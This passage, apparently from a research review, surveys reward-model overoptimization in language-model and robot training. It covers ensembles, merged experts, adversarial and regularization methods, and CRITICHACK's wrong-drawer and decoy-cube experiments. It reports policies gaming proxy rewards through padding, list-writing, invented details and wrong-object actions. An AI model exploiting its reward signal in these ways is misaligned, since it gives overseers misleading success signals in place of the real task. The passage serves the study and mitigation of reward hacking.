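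The choice of score mattered more under PPO than under best-of-n. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies and noisy labels, the ensemble mean beat single reward models on 72% of prompts under best-of-n and 56% under PPO. The variance penalty raised the best-of-n figure to 74% and the PPO figure to 63%. Disagreement between members helps explain the difference. When PPO maximized the mean of 44-million-parameter proxies trained on noisy labels, the variance between members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, compared with about 1.2 times with the variance penalty.

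Validation loss did not predict which proxies were robust. Among five 44-million-parameter models, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization under best-of-n, while some with lower losses did. The study also found a noticeable difference between ensembles of three and four members, but little between four and five. Ahmed and colleagues cited the study as a reason to use only three heads, but its results support using four better than three.

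Some failures may escape the gold model. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained with a single reward model repeated that the airport is "a major hub" until it reached the length limit. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty did not repeat themselves, but they placed the airport 43 miles away and 70 miles east of the city, respectively. It is about 14 miles south of the centre. This is a single example from a small policy, but it suggests that an ensemble can remove an obvious exploit without removing invented details.

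### Reward models with separate pretraining

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much ensemble members gain from separate pretraining. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), using different starting weights and different samples of the same text collection. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, replying as an assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article. The first two used human preferences, and the third used labels for whether one text follows from another.

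The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. On Reddit summaries, those with 3 billion parameters averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more on the answers that optimization selected. When one of them chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice an average of 2.21 points higher than a random summary. Reward models from the same pretraining run scored the chosen summaries 1.96 points higher than random ones, and those from other runs scored them only 1.68 points higher.

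The choosing model overstated its gain by 0.53 points, as measured by models from other pretraining runs. Models from its own pretraining run would have detected only 0.25 points of that, or 47%. The share was 29% for the 770-million-parameter models and 27% for the smallest. For assistant replies with best-of-32, the shares were 59%, 48% and 36%, from largest to smallest. Ensemble members that share a pretraining run therefore miss much of the inflation that separately pretrained members would detect, although the larger models missed less.

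For the optimization tests, each ensemble had five members that differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning. A larger T5 model, trained on the same preferences, judged the results. With 3-billion-parameter members and the mean score, the win rates over the starting policy under best-of-n were:

| Task | One reward model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best-of-64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
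| Assistant replies, best-of-32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Taking the minimum of the members' scores generally worked less well than taking the mean, except with the smallest members on summaries. Eisenstein and colleagues kept the scores centred on zero with the penalty that *RewardUQ* later used, so constant offsets between members are unlikely to explain the minimum's worse results.

PPO moved the policies much further, and the advantage of separate pretraining then depended strongly on size. The next table shows the average score that the larger T5 model gave the trained policies. The ensembles again used the mean.

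| Task and KL penalty | Member size | One reward model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, β = 0.025 | 220 million | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| Assistant, β = 0.025 | 770 million | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| Assistant, β = 0.025 | 3 billion | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| Summaries, β = 0.01 | 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| Summaries, β = 0.01 | 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
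| Summaries, β = 0.01 | 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With 3-billion-parameter members, an ensemble that shared one pretraining run achieved most of the benefit, and nearly all of it on summaries. This is encouraging for LoRA ensembles, but the comparison is imperfect. Policies trained with the same β can end up at different distances from the starting policy, and the judge was trained on the same preferences as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on these preferences, to judge the 3-billion-parameter runs, they found more overoptimization, and win rates fell at high KL divergence.

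### Exploits that fooled every member

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the policies' writing that the ensemble should have prevented. They used the mean of five separately pretrained reward models with 770 million parameters, and found five such changes:

| Task | Change during PPO |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Lists appeared in about 50% of answers, compared with 8% in the preference data |
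| Reddit summaries | Length doubled |
| Reddit summaries | The longest sequence of characters shared with the post doubled |
| News summaries | Length fell rapidly |
| News summaries | The share containing numbers fell rapidly |

The changes make sense as ways to raise the score, because copying from a post is a safe way to summarize it, and a short news summary without numbers contains few claims that could contradict the article. But policies trained against the ensemble drifted in much the same way as those trained against its individual members.

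Rater bias does not easily explain the lists, because preferred and rejected answers in the training data contained them about equally often. The reward models must have come to prefer lists by extrapolating in similar ways, despite their separate pretraining. Lists reached about 50% with three of the five members and with the ensemble. Taking the minimum reward might have limited lists more if the other two members rewarded them less, but Eisenstein and colleagues show this analysis only for the mean.

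In the summary data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so length was a weak cue. PPO produced summaries far longer than any in the data. Suppose three reward models give 0.009, 0.010 and 0.011 undeserved points for each extra word. A summary with 200 extra words then gains 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 points. The models disagree more as the summary gets longer, but taking the minimum of their scores still adds 1.8 undeserved points.

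### What a shared backbone implies

To see what these results imply for cheap ensembles, divide a reward model's error into three independent parts. One part, with variance c, is common to all reward models trained on the same preferences. Another, with variance p, comes from the pretraining run, and a third, with variance f, from fine-tuning. Averaging k members leaves an error variance of

shared pretraining: c + p + f/k

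separate pretraining: c + (p + f)/k

With c = 0.3, p = 0.3, f = 0.4 and five members, the first formula gives 0.68 and the second gives 0.44, compared with 1 for a single model. LoRA members on one backbone follow the first formula, although their f may differ from that of fully fine-tuned models. Heads on a jointly trained backbone also share most of the fine-tuning. If three quarters of f comes from the backbone and one quarter from the head, averaging five heads leaves 0.92. Averaging LoRA members or heads does not reduce p, and no ensemble in this model can reduce c.

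The claim that LoRA and head ensembles inherit this limit is an inference, not an experimental result. Eisenstein and colleagues note that existing work on LoRA ensembles covers only members with the same pretraining, and no published study seems to have optimized policies against LoRA members on separately pretrained backbones. The inference could also be too pessimistic, because LoRA members can differ more than fully fine-tuned copies, as *LoRA-Ensemble* found for images. Ahmed and colleagues found that three heads did about as well as three complete models, but this does not settle the question because those models also shared their pretraining.

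Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 pretrained networks, so a direct test is possible. One could train a LoRA member on each of the five networks of one size and compare this ensemble with five LoRA members trained on a single network. The first ensemble would lose most of LoRA's storage advantage, since each member would need its own backbone.

### Merging several experts into one reward model

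Another way to cut the cost of an ensemble is to merge its members after training. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, make eight copies of each feed-forward step they modify in a pretrained network. One copy, the shared expert, processes every token. A small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on preferences, a weighted average of the eight copies' parameters replaces them:

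merged parameters = 0.75 · shared expert + the sum of gₑ · expert e

The seven weights gₑ add up to 0.25. Fu and Xue tune them on 1,000 comparisons, but with at most 200 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, the weights can hardly change, so the result is close to a fixed average of the experts. If this stage uses the same type of optimizer as the rest of the training, each weight stays between about 3.4% and 3.7%. Averaging the experts' parameters differs from averaging their scores because the network is nonlinear.

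The merged model scores answers as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four complete models takes 4.04 times as long. Training the merged model takes about two hours, compared with one hour for an ordinary model and four for the ensemble. All the methods train complete networks, so the merged model's saving over the ensemble is mainly in scoring.

Fu and Xue optimized a TinyLlama policy with 1.1 billion parameters for 3,000 PPO steps. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With merged models trained using four or six routed experts, it generally stayed above that of the four-model ensembles, although it still declined after its peak. GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from the policy trained with the six-expert version with those of other policies:

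| Opponent's reward model | Win | Tie | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

The advantage over the ensemble mean is small, and the four-expert version lost to it more often than it won (17.1% against 11.8%). The gold model learned from the same human preferences as the proxies, so it may share their errors. The results also depended on the shared expert's weight. Lowering it from 0.75 to 0.1 led to overoptimization, with the proxy score rising and the gold score falling late in training.

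The baselines may have been weak. In a separate accuracy test on preferences for helpful answers, the ordinary TinyLlama reward model was right 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. The ensemble mean reached 55.0% and the six-expert model 57.6%. With 500 test pairs, chance can shift each figure by about two points. Fu and Xue cite work on linear heads and LoRA ensembles but use neither as a baseline.

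### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Unlike merging, *Adv-RM* trains a reward model on new kinds of bad answers. The method, introduced in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), searches for low-quality answers that the reward model scores highly and adds them to its training data. It found surprising failures in leading reward models, and retraining on the answers it found made subsequent reinforcement learning more stable and improved its results.

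Adv-RM searches for bad answers with high scores by looking for disagreement among the reward models in its ensemble, so it may miss an answer that they all overrate. The list-writing and padding exploits that Eisenstein and colleagues found are of this kind. The full method takes about three times as much compute as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, so reducing that would be useful. Replacing the complete models with LoRA members or heads would make the search use less compute, but it could miss more answers that every member overrates if those members share more of their errors.

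### Changing the policy's training

A developer can also leave the reward model's errors in place and make the policy less likely to exploit them. The KL penalty does this by discouraging any move away from the starting policy, even toward answers that the reward model scores accurately. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) penalizes only moves away from the reward model's training data.

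To recognize such moves, the method keeps the language model's original output layer alongside the reward head and trains that layer to predict the next token in the preference data. If the layer gives a token in the policy's answer a probability below 0.0001, the method treats the token as unsupported. PPO's critic, a second network, predicts the reward a partial answer will eventually receive. The method trains the critic to predict a very low value, −15, after any unsupported token, which discourages the policy from producing it.

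Unsupported tokens were a useful warning sign. In three runs of ordinary PPO with different random seeds, the proxy's accuracy was 72 to 76% on comparisons whose answers contained only supported tokens, but 58 to 62% on those with unsupported ones. The share of answers with unsupported tokens grew during training.

Dai and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The baselines included PPO with a KL penalty and ensembles of four complete reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Most baselines overoptimized, while the gold score under the new method kept rising and ended highest for all three proxy sizes. Answers grew almost to the maximum length under the ensemble with a variance penalty, as they did under ordinary PPO. This looks like another case of all members rewarding padding, although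 taking the minimum of their scores kept answers shorter.

In a further test without a gold reward model, GPT-4o compared each trained policy with the starting policy. The method won 61.5% of comparisons after 158 steps, PPO with the ensemble minimum 51.8%, and ordinary PPO 46.8%. The baselines did not include parameter-efficient ensembles.

The check works on single tokens, so it cannot directly detect padding made of ordinary sentences. It may still discourage length indirectly, because a longer answer is more likely to contain a token below the threshold. If one token in 1,000 in normal text falls below it, about 10% of 100-token answers and about 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one such token.

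### How easily an advantage changes sign

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses only the current reward model and the policy's own answers. Its method builds on a variant of GRPO, which samples K answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score to get its advantage Aⱼ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, so an error that flips the advantage's sign moves the policy in the wrong direction.

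With a linear reward head w, the advantage is w · (hⱼ − h̄), where hⱼ is the answer's final vector and h̄ is the group's average vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε‖hⱼ − h̄‖. The smallest change that can bring it to zero therefore has length

Δⱼ = |Aⱼ| / ‖hⱼ − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δⱼ. Suppose ε = 0.25. An answer with an advantage of 2 and a vector 10 units from the group average has Δ = 0.2, so its new advantage is −0.5. An answer with an advantage of 1 and a vector 2 units from the average has Δ = 0.5, so its new advantage is 0.5. Training then discourages the higher-scoring answer because its advantage is small relative to its vector's distance from the average.

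This method resembles an ensemble of every reward head within a distance ε of the trained one, with the least favourable head chosen separately for each answer. Unlike a Bayesian head, it treats all directions as equally uncertain, including those that the preference data determines well. Ono and colleagues prove that replacing the fixed distance with one based on the training data gives the Bayesian counterpart, which they avoid because it requires that data. The method also cannot detect an exploit that every answer in a group uses equally, because the exploit cancels out of the advantages and of hⱼ − h̄.

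They compared the method with an ensemble of three smaller reward models with a variance penalty, the method of Dai and colleagues, and AdvPO, which also estimates uncertainty from the final vector. The table shows win rates against human-written reference answers, judged by a separate model. Plain training uses one reward model and no extra defence.

| Task and policy | Plain | Ensemble | Dai et al. | AdvPO | Sign-based |
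|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia, 1 billion | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia, 2.8 billion | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen, 3 billion | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen, 1.5 billion | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen, 3 billion | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

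The sign-based method did best in five of the six settings, and its training steps took about as long as those of plain training. Its advantage over plain training was small on summaries with the 3-billion-parameter policy. It also did not replace the KL penalty, since the gold score collapsed at β = 0.001 with or without the sign-based method. Dai and colleagues' method did worse than plain training in two settings, although it had beaten every baseline in their own experiments. Many of the baseline figures come from a single training run, and researchers may tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones.

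Ono and colleagues used three smaller members so that the ensemble would be about as large as the single reward model. This ensemble did worse than plain training on all four summary tasks. On instructions, plain training left the policy worse than its starting point, while the ensemble kept it at about its starting level. Members of a LoRA or head ensemble don't have to be smaller, because they share one full-size backbone. These results are therefore evidence against splitting a fixed number of parameters among small complete models, not against ensembles that share a backbone.

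### Costs and missing comparisons

| Method | Parameters trained | Cost | Optimization test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete models, shared pretraining | All, once per member | One scoring pass per member | Best-of-n up to 12,500; PPO | Prevented overoptimization with gold-model labels, pessimistic scores and a weak KL penalty; often failed with human labels |
| Complete models, separate pretraining | All, including pretraining | One scoring pass per member | Best-of-n up to 64; PPO | Usually better than shared pretraining; five exploits remained |
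| Merged experts | All, with eight copies of some layers | One scoring pass; twice the training time | PPO | Small lead over four-model ensembles; some overoptimization remained |
| Adversarial training | Reward model, retrained on added answers | About three times standard reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | More stable training; can miss errors shared by the ensemble |
| Behaviour-supported regularization | All, plus the original output layer | One scoring pass; 25 to 32% longer training steps | PPO | Highest gold score in its own study; mixed results in a later one |
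| Advantage-sign weighting | None beyond the reward model | One scoring pass; no noticeable slowdown | GRPO variant | Highest win rate in five of six settings |

Fu and Xue, Dai and colleagues, and Ono and colleagues all used ensembles of separately fine-tuned models as baselines, but none tested ensembles of heads on one backbone or of LoRA adapters. Their results can't be combined with those of Ahmed and colleagues to rank the lower-compute methods, because the studies used different proxies, policies, gold models and KL penalties.

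Developers can also combine an ensemble with a change to the policy's training. The mean score of several linear heads equals the score of one linear head with their average weights, so the sign-based method applies directly. It also applies to the mean of LoRA members if developers join the members' final vectors into one long vector. Nobody seems to have tested either combination.

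## Robot experiments with visual reward models

Researchers can test for exploitation more directly with robots than with chatbots. A simulator records where every object ends up, so they can check the true outcome without a gold model that might share the reward model's errors. The reward model usually receives only camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer".

### Scoring a video against an instruction

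To use a vision-language model as a reward model, researchers give it several frames of the robot's attempt together with the instruction. Some ask whether the robot completed the task and use the answer, 1 or 0, or the probability of success. Others ask for a rating from 1 to 5 and average the possible ratings s, weighted by the probability p(s) that the model gives to each:

reward = (sum of s · p(s) − 1) / 4

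If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a 5, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.1 to a 3, the average rating is 4.5 and the reward is 0.875. A third approach turns the video and the instruction into vectors v and t of length 1 and uses their similarity, v · t, as the reward.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models that rate a robot's progress from 1 to 5. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, freezing the part that processes images. Large collections of robot videos contain mostly successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a failure for "clean the pot on the stove". Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error on their benchmark from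 0.85 to 1.45 points.

They then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Source of rewards | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

In simulation, a reward model's held-out accuracy correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. Lee and colleagues conclude that offline accuracy is a good guide to results after reinforcement learning. But a success rate doesn't measure what the robot does when it fails, and a policy can become more successful while learning a harmful habit.

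### Prompts that stand for ways of failing

Videos of people seldom show failed attempts. A model trained on them may distinguish opening a drawer from closing one, but not notice that a robot closed the drawer only halfway. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adapt2Reward*, addressed this with failure prompts, which are soft prompts that each represent one way of failing at a task. They started from a video-language model pretrained on human data and added 280 successful and 280 failed robot videos for each training task. The training works as follows:

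1. For each task, turn the failed videos into vectors and group similar ones into three clusters.
2. Give each cluster k a trainable prompt P_k of two vectors and place it before the embedded instruction E. The text encoder turns the sequence [P_k; E] into a failure vector f_k.
3. Train each successful video's vector v to match the vector t of its plain instruction better than the failure vectors or the instructions of other videos.
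4. Train each failed video's vector to match its own cluster's failure vector better than the plain instruction or the task's other failure vectors.
5. Regroup the failed videos after each pass through the data.

For step 3, training raises the fraction

e^(v·t/τ) / (sum of e^(v·tⱼ/τ) over the batch + sum of e^(v·f_k/τ) over the clusters)

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly small differences in similarity count. For the task of closing a drawer, the clusters were easy to interpret. In one, the robot moved around without touching the drawer. In another it closed the drawer and opened it again, and in the third it lined up with the drawer but didn't finish closing it.

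Adapt2Reward's failure prompts amount to only six vectors per task, but the method is not parameter-efficient, because Yang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned everything except the text encoder. The model scores a new attempt by comparing the video with the plain instruction, without a failure prompt, so the prompts help only by changing what the rest of the network learns during training. The paper does not include an experiment that trains only the prompts, so it is unclear how much they can do with frozen weights.

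For the test on new instructions, the reward models were trained on robot videos of three tasks, such as opening a drawer, plus varying amounts of human video. They were then tested on four other tasks, such as closing the drawer. DVD and LIV are earlier visual reward models. The table gives success rates in percent. Random actions succeeded 15% of the time.

| Training videos | DVD | LIV | Adapt2Reward |
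|---|---|---|---|
| Robot only | 19.0 | 27.6 | 29.9 |
| Robot and 3 human tasks | 28.3 | 36.3 | 44.7 |
| Robot and 6 human tasks | 31.9 | 38.8 | 69.3 |
| Robot and 9 human tasks | 40.1 | 39.0 | 67.0 |

With robot videos alone, Adapt2Reward barely beat LIV, so most of its lead depended on combining failure prompts with varied human data. DVD and LIV also received no failed videos. In a separate comparison, failure prompts worked better than an ordinary success-or-failure loss on the same failed videos, and leaving out the failed videos worked worst. Adapt2Reward beat the best earlier method by more than 28% on average in another test, which covered the training environment and three versions with changed colours, camera angles or object positions.

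The optimization in these tests was mild. The robot's planner generated 300 random action sequences, a second network predicted a video of each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose video scored highest. This is best-of-300 sampling, which has a KL divergence of about 4.7 nats from random movement. Random movements seldom contain an elaborate exploit.

Yang, Chen and colleagues also trained policies with reinforcement learning on 68 simulated tasks, using robot videos of only 12 of them to train the reward model. Most of the policies matched or beat policies trained on hand-written rewards. This is a harder test, and it measured true success, but the paper gives only final success rates, so success may have peaked earlier in training. Extra objects in the scene sometimes lowered the success rate. For pushing a box onto a book, it fell from 93% to 61%, although it fell to 39% with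 an older reward model. The paper does not report whether the robot pushed the wrong object.

### Rewriting the instruction

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) tunes only the wording of the reward model's instruction and leaves all the model's weights unchanged. Its method, Demo2Reward, gives five frames to a Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion parameters, which answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. With the original instructions, the model often answered 1 too early. In one run, a policy learning to put a nut on a peg collected more and more reward without ever completing the task.

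Demo2Reward needs three demonstrations of a task in simulation, or ten on a real robot. It cuts each demonstration off at every time step, which gives many short clips, and labels each clip by whether the task was complete at that point. A second vision-language model receives the current instruction, its error rates and five misjudged clips, and proposes a new wording. Demo2Reward keeps the new wording if it improves

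(share of unfinished clips scored 0) + 0.01 · (share of finished clips scored 1)

Because the weight is small, avoiding false rewards on another 1% of the unfinished clips raises the score as much as going from recognizing no successes to recognizing all of them. An instruction that never gives a reward therefore scores 1.00, just below the 1.01 of a perfect one. To avoid getting stuck on such an instruction, Gumbsch and colleagues ran ten searches of 100 steps for each task and kept the best result.

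| Task | False rewards, before → after | Successes recognized, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

For the can, the new wording removed many false rewards that a policy could have exploited. The original instruction for the stick gave no rewards, so the new wording helped there by rewarding successes. All these figures come from the clips that guided the search, and nearly identical clips from three demonstrations provide little independent evidence. The unfinished clips also come from successful demonstrations. They can teach the method that holding a can above a container is not enough, but none shows a robot putting the wrong can in the container.

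The policies trained afterwards provide better evidence. In simulation, the tuned instructions raised success rates by up to 40% over the originals and worked with two learning algorithms. On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the tuned instruction did about as well as one trained on true success, and after about 100 episodes its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction. RoboReward did not lead to consistent success in the simulated tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that its training on real-world videos may not transfer well to simulation.

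Like a soft prompt, Demo2Reward changes only the input of a frozen model. But it tunes words instead of vectors and searches by trial and error instead of following a gradient, so its results are only indirect evidence about soft prompts. One advantage of words is that people can read them. One tuned instruction for closing a box describes a box that the gripper has lifted off the table, with a green dot visible on top, and never mentions closing or a cover. Another describes a blue stick as red. Policies trained with different tuned instructions reached similar success rates, so such descriptions can work when they match how the model interprets the images. But a more heavily optimized policy might satisfy the words without doing the task, and the same flaw would be much harder to spot in trained vectors.

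### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy can become more successful and also learn to exploit the reward model. The task was for a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further out.

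The main reward model was Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame served as the reward. The policy was a diffusion policy, which generates movements by removing random noise step by step. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned its 252 million movement-generating parameters with PPO for 5,040 episodes per run. As a control, they ran the same training with the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward.

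The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts, and 14.1% of attempts were wrong-object failures. The table shows the changes after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward, 8 billion | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point increase under the true signal is within the margin of error. All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes, as did three more on a second machine. The policies trained on Robometer and on true completion ended at nearly the same KL divergence from the starting policy, so a difference in optimization pressure doesn't explain the result. Monitoring only the success rate would have shown steady improvement.

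Luo and colleagues saw the same behavior when they ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Robometer training nearly tripled wrong-object failures. The two trained policies differ by 14.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is uncertain.

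### How overall accuracy hid the error

Robometer had looked accurate on the starting policy's attempts, with an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC, the usual measure, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. But when Luo and colleagues compared successes only with wrong-object failures, the AUROC was 0.539, little better than guessing.

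The two figures are consistent because the overall AUROC is a weighted average. Let S stand for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for all other failures and F for all failures together. Then

AUROC(S, F) = λ · AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(S, N)

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The 512 attempts comprised 88 successes, 72 wrong-object failures and 352 other failures. Pairing every success with every failure gives 88 × 424 = 37,312 pairs, of which only 88 × 72 = 6,336 involve a wrong-object failure. So λ = 72/424, or about 0.17. With an AUROC of 0.914 against the other failures, the total is

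0.17 · 0.539 + 0.83 · 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Most failed attempts hardly moved any drawer and were easy to recognize, and they dominate the average. The overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, and only 0.93 if it had ranked them all below every success. Robometer could therefore get a respectable overall score however well or badly it handled wrong-object failures, which matter most.

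Luo and colleagues found the cause by rescoring the same videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly all of Robometer's scores dropped to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", however, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. RoboReward also rated the middle-drawer attempts higher on average (4.91 versus 4.83), even though its training had included videos paired with the wrong instruction.

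### Which failures grow during training

Wrong-object failures became more common because their average reward of 0.61, though below the 0.64 average for successes, was above the overall average of 0.32. Under the exponential reweighting formula for the optimal policy, when the KL penalty is strong, any group of attempts grows if its average reward is above the overall average. The other failures averaged about 0.18, so optimization replaced them with both successes and wrong-object failures.

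Luo and colleagues checked this by reweighting the starting policy's attempts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. The calculation predicted that successes would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. The prediction is approximate because reweighting can only change how often existing behaviour occurs, while the policy can also learn new movements in training.

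Under stronger optimization, only the highest scores matter, and success can fall. A simpler experiment froze the policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise patterns, each of which tended to lead to a particular movement. With Robometer as the reward and GRPO as the algorithm, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 in one run and from 10 to 4 in another. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53. The KL divergence from a uniform choice among 24 patterns is at most log 24, or about 3.2 nats, so severe overoptimization doesn't always require a large divergence.

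### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a test that requires no policy training. Researchers run the starting policy once, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they would replace, training will probably make them more common. The test takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040 episodes. The prediction was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried the test, and they made seven of the predictions before training.

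It is hard to decide which attempts a failure would replace. In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a similar cube nearby as a decoy. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy replaced stacking the target rather than an unsuccessful attempt. The right comparison was therefore between the scores for stacking the decoy and stacking the target.

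| Position of the decoy | Score for decoy stacks | Score for target stacks | Average score | Decoy stacks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 20% → 69% |
| First | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 18% → 0% |

Comparing decoy stacks with the average of all attempts, as in the drawer task, would have predicted an increase in both rows, so the check depends on knowing how the policy makes its choices. It also covers only the kinds of failure that someone has thought to label, a limitation shared by fixed lists of exploits in text.

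### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without changing the reward model. After each attempt, they restored the simulator's state at each of the eight frames, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the images again. Robometer then scored the new images. If the robot had opened only the upper drawer, the new images showed that drawer in its original position, so the robot seemed to have achieved little.

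This lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Policies trained on the new scores succeeded 14.1 points more often, while their rate of wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, similar to the results of training on true completion. On the physical robot, these policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies. In the stacking task with the decoy in the second position, decoy stacks no longer occurred and success rose from 19% to 82%.

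In one control, rendering the scene again without moving any objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. In a second control, withholding the reward whenever another object had moved more than a millimetre made the policy worse, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful attempts had also nudged another drawer. Moving objects back needs no labels for the attempts, but it does need a simulator and a list of the objects each instruction refers to.

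### A small classifier on frozen features

As a further control, Luo and colleagues trained a verifier that estimates whether an attempt at the drawer task succeeded. It is a logistic classifier whose 256 inputs are computed from the camera features of the policy's image encoder. That encoder stayed frozen during the policy's training, so the verifier is close to a linear reward head on a frozen backbone, with 257 trained parameters.

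They tested it on another starting policy, which had already been trained with learned rewards. This policy began at 23.0% success and 16.6% wrong-object failures.

| Reward | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +8.4 | +3.8 |
| Verifier | +15.8 | −1.2 |
| Robometer multiplied by verifier | +15.5 | −0.6 |

The verifier prevented the increase in wrong-object failures, and adding Robometer to it didn't help further. The verifier's small size probably doesn't explain its success. Luo and colleagues trained it on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator. Three quarters of these came from earlier development experiments, some with policies that had already been optimized against a learned reward, so the verifier could learn from the kinds of failure that optimization produces. None of its training examples came from the runs in the table, but it covers only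 one task and would need new labels for another.

For the stacking task, they used an ensemble of three small nonlinear networks on the same kind of frozen features, trained on 2,536 labelled attempts in its larger version. These attempts also included some by previously trained policies. In the simpler setup with 24 noise patterns and a blue decoy, policies trained on this ensemble succeeded in 50 to 63 of 64 attempts, compared with 2 to 6 for policies trained on LIV. They did not test a single network from the ensemble, so it is unknown how much ensembling contributed.

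Luo and colleagues kept Robometer and RoboReward frozen in all these experiments and did not try to adapt either with a soft prompt, adapters or LoRA, so their results do not show that such adaptation fails. A test of it must measure how the adapted model scores each kind of failure and how often each kind occurs after optimization, as these results show. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on videos of the right action applied to another object in the scene. LoRA or a soft prompt trained on such videos might correct the error, provided the frozen weights already distinguish the drawers well enough.

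### Different words for the same task

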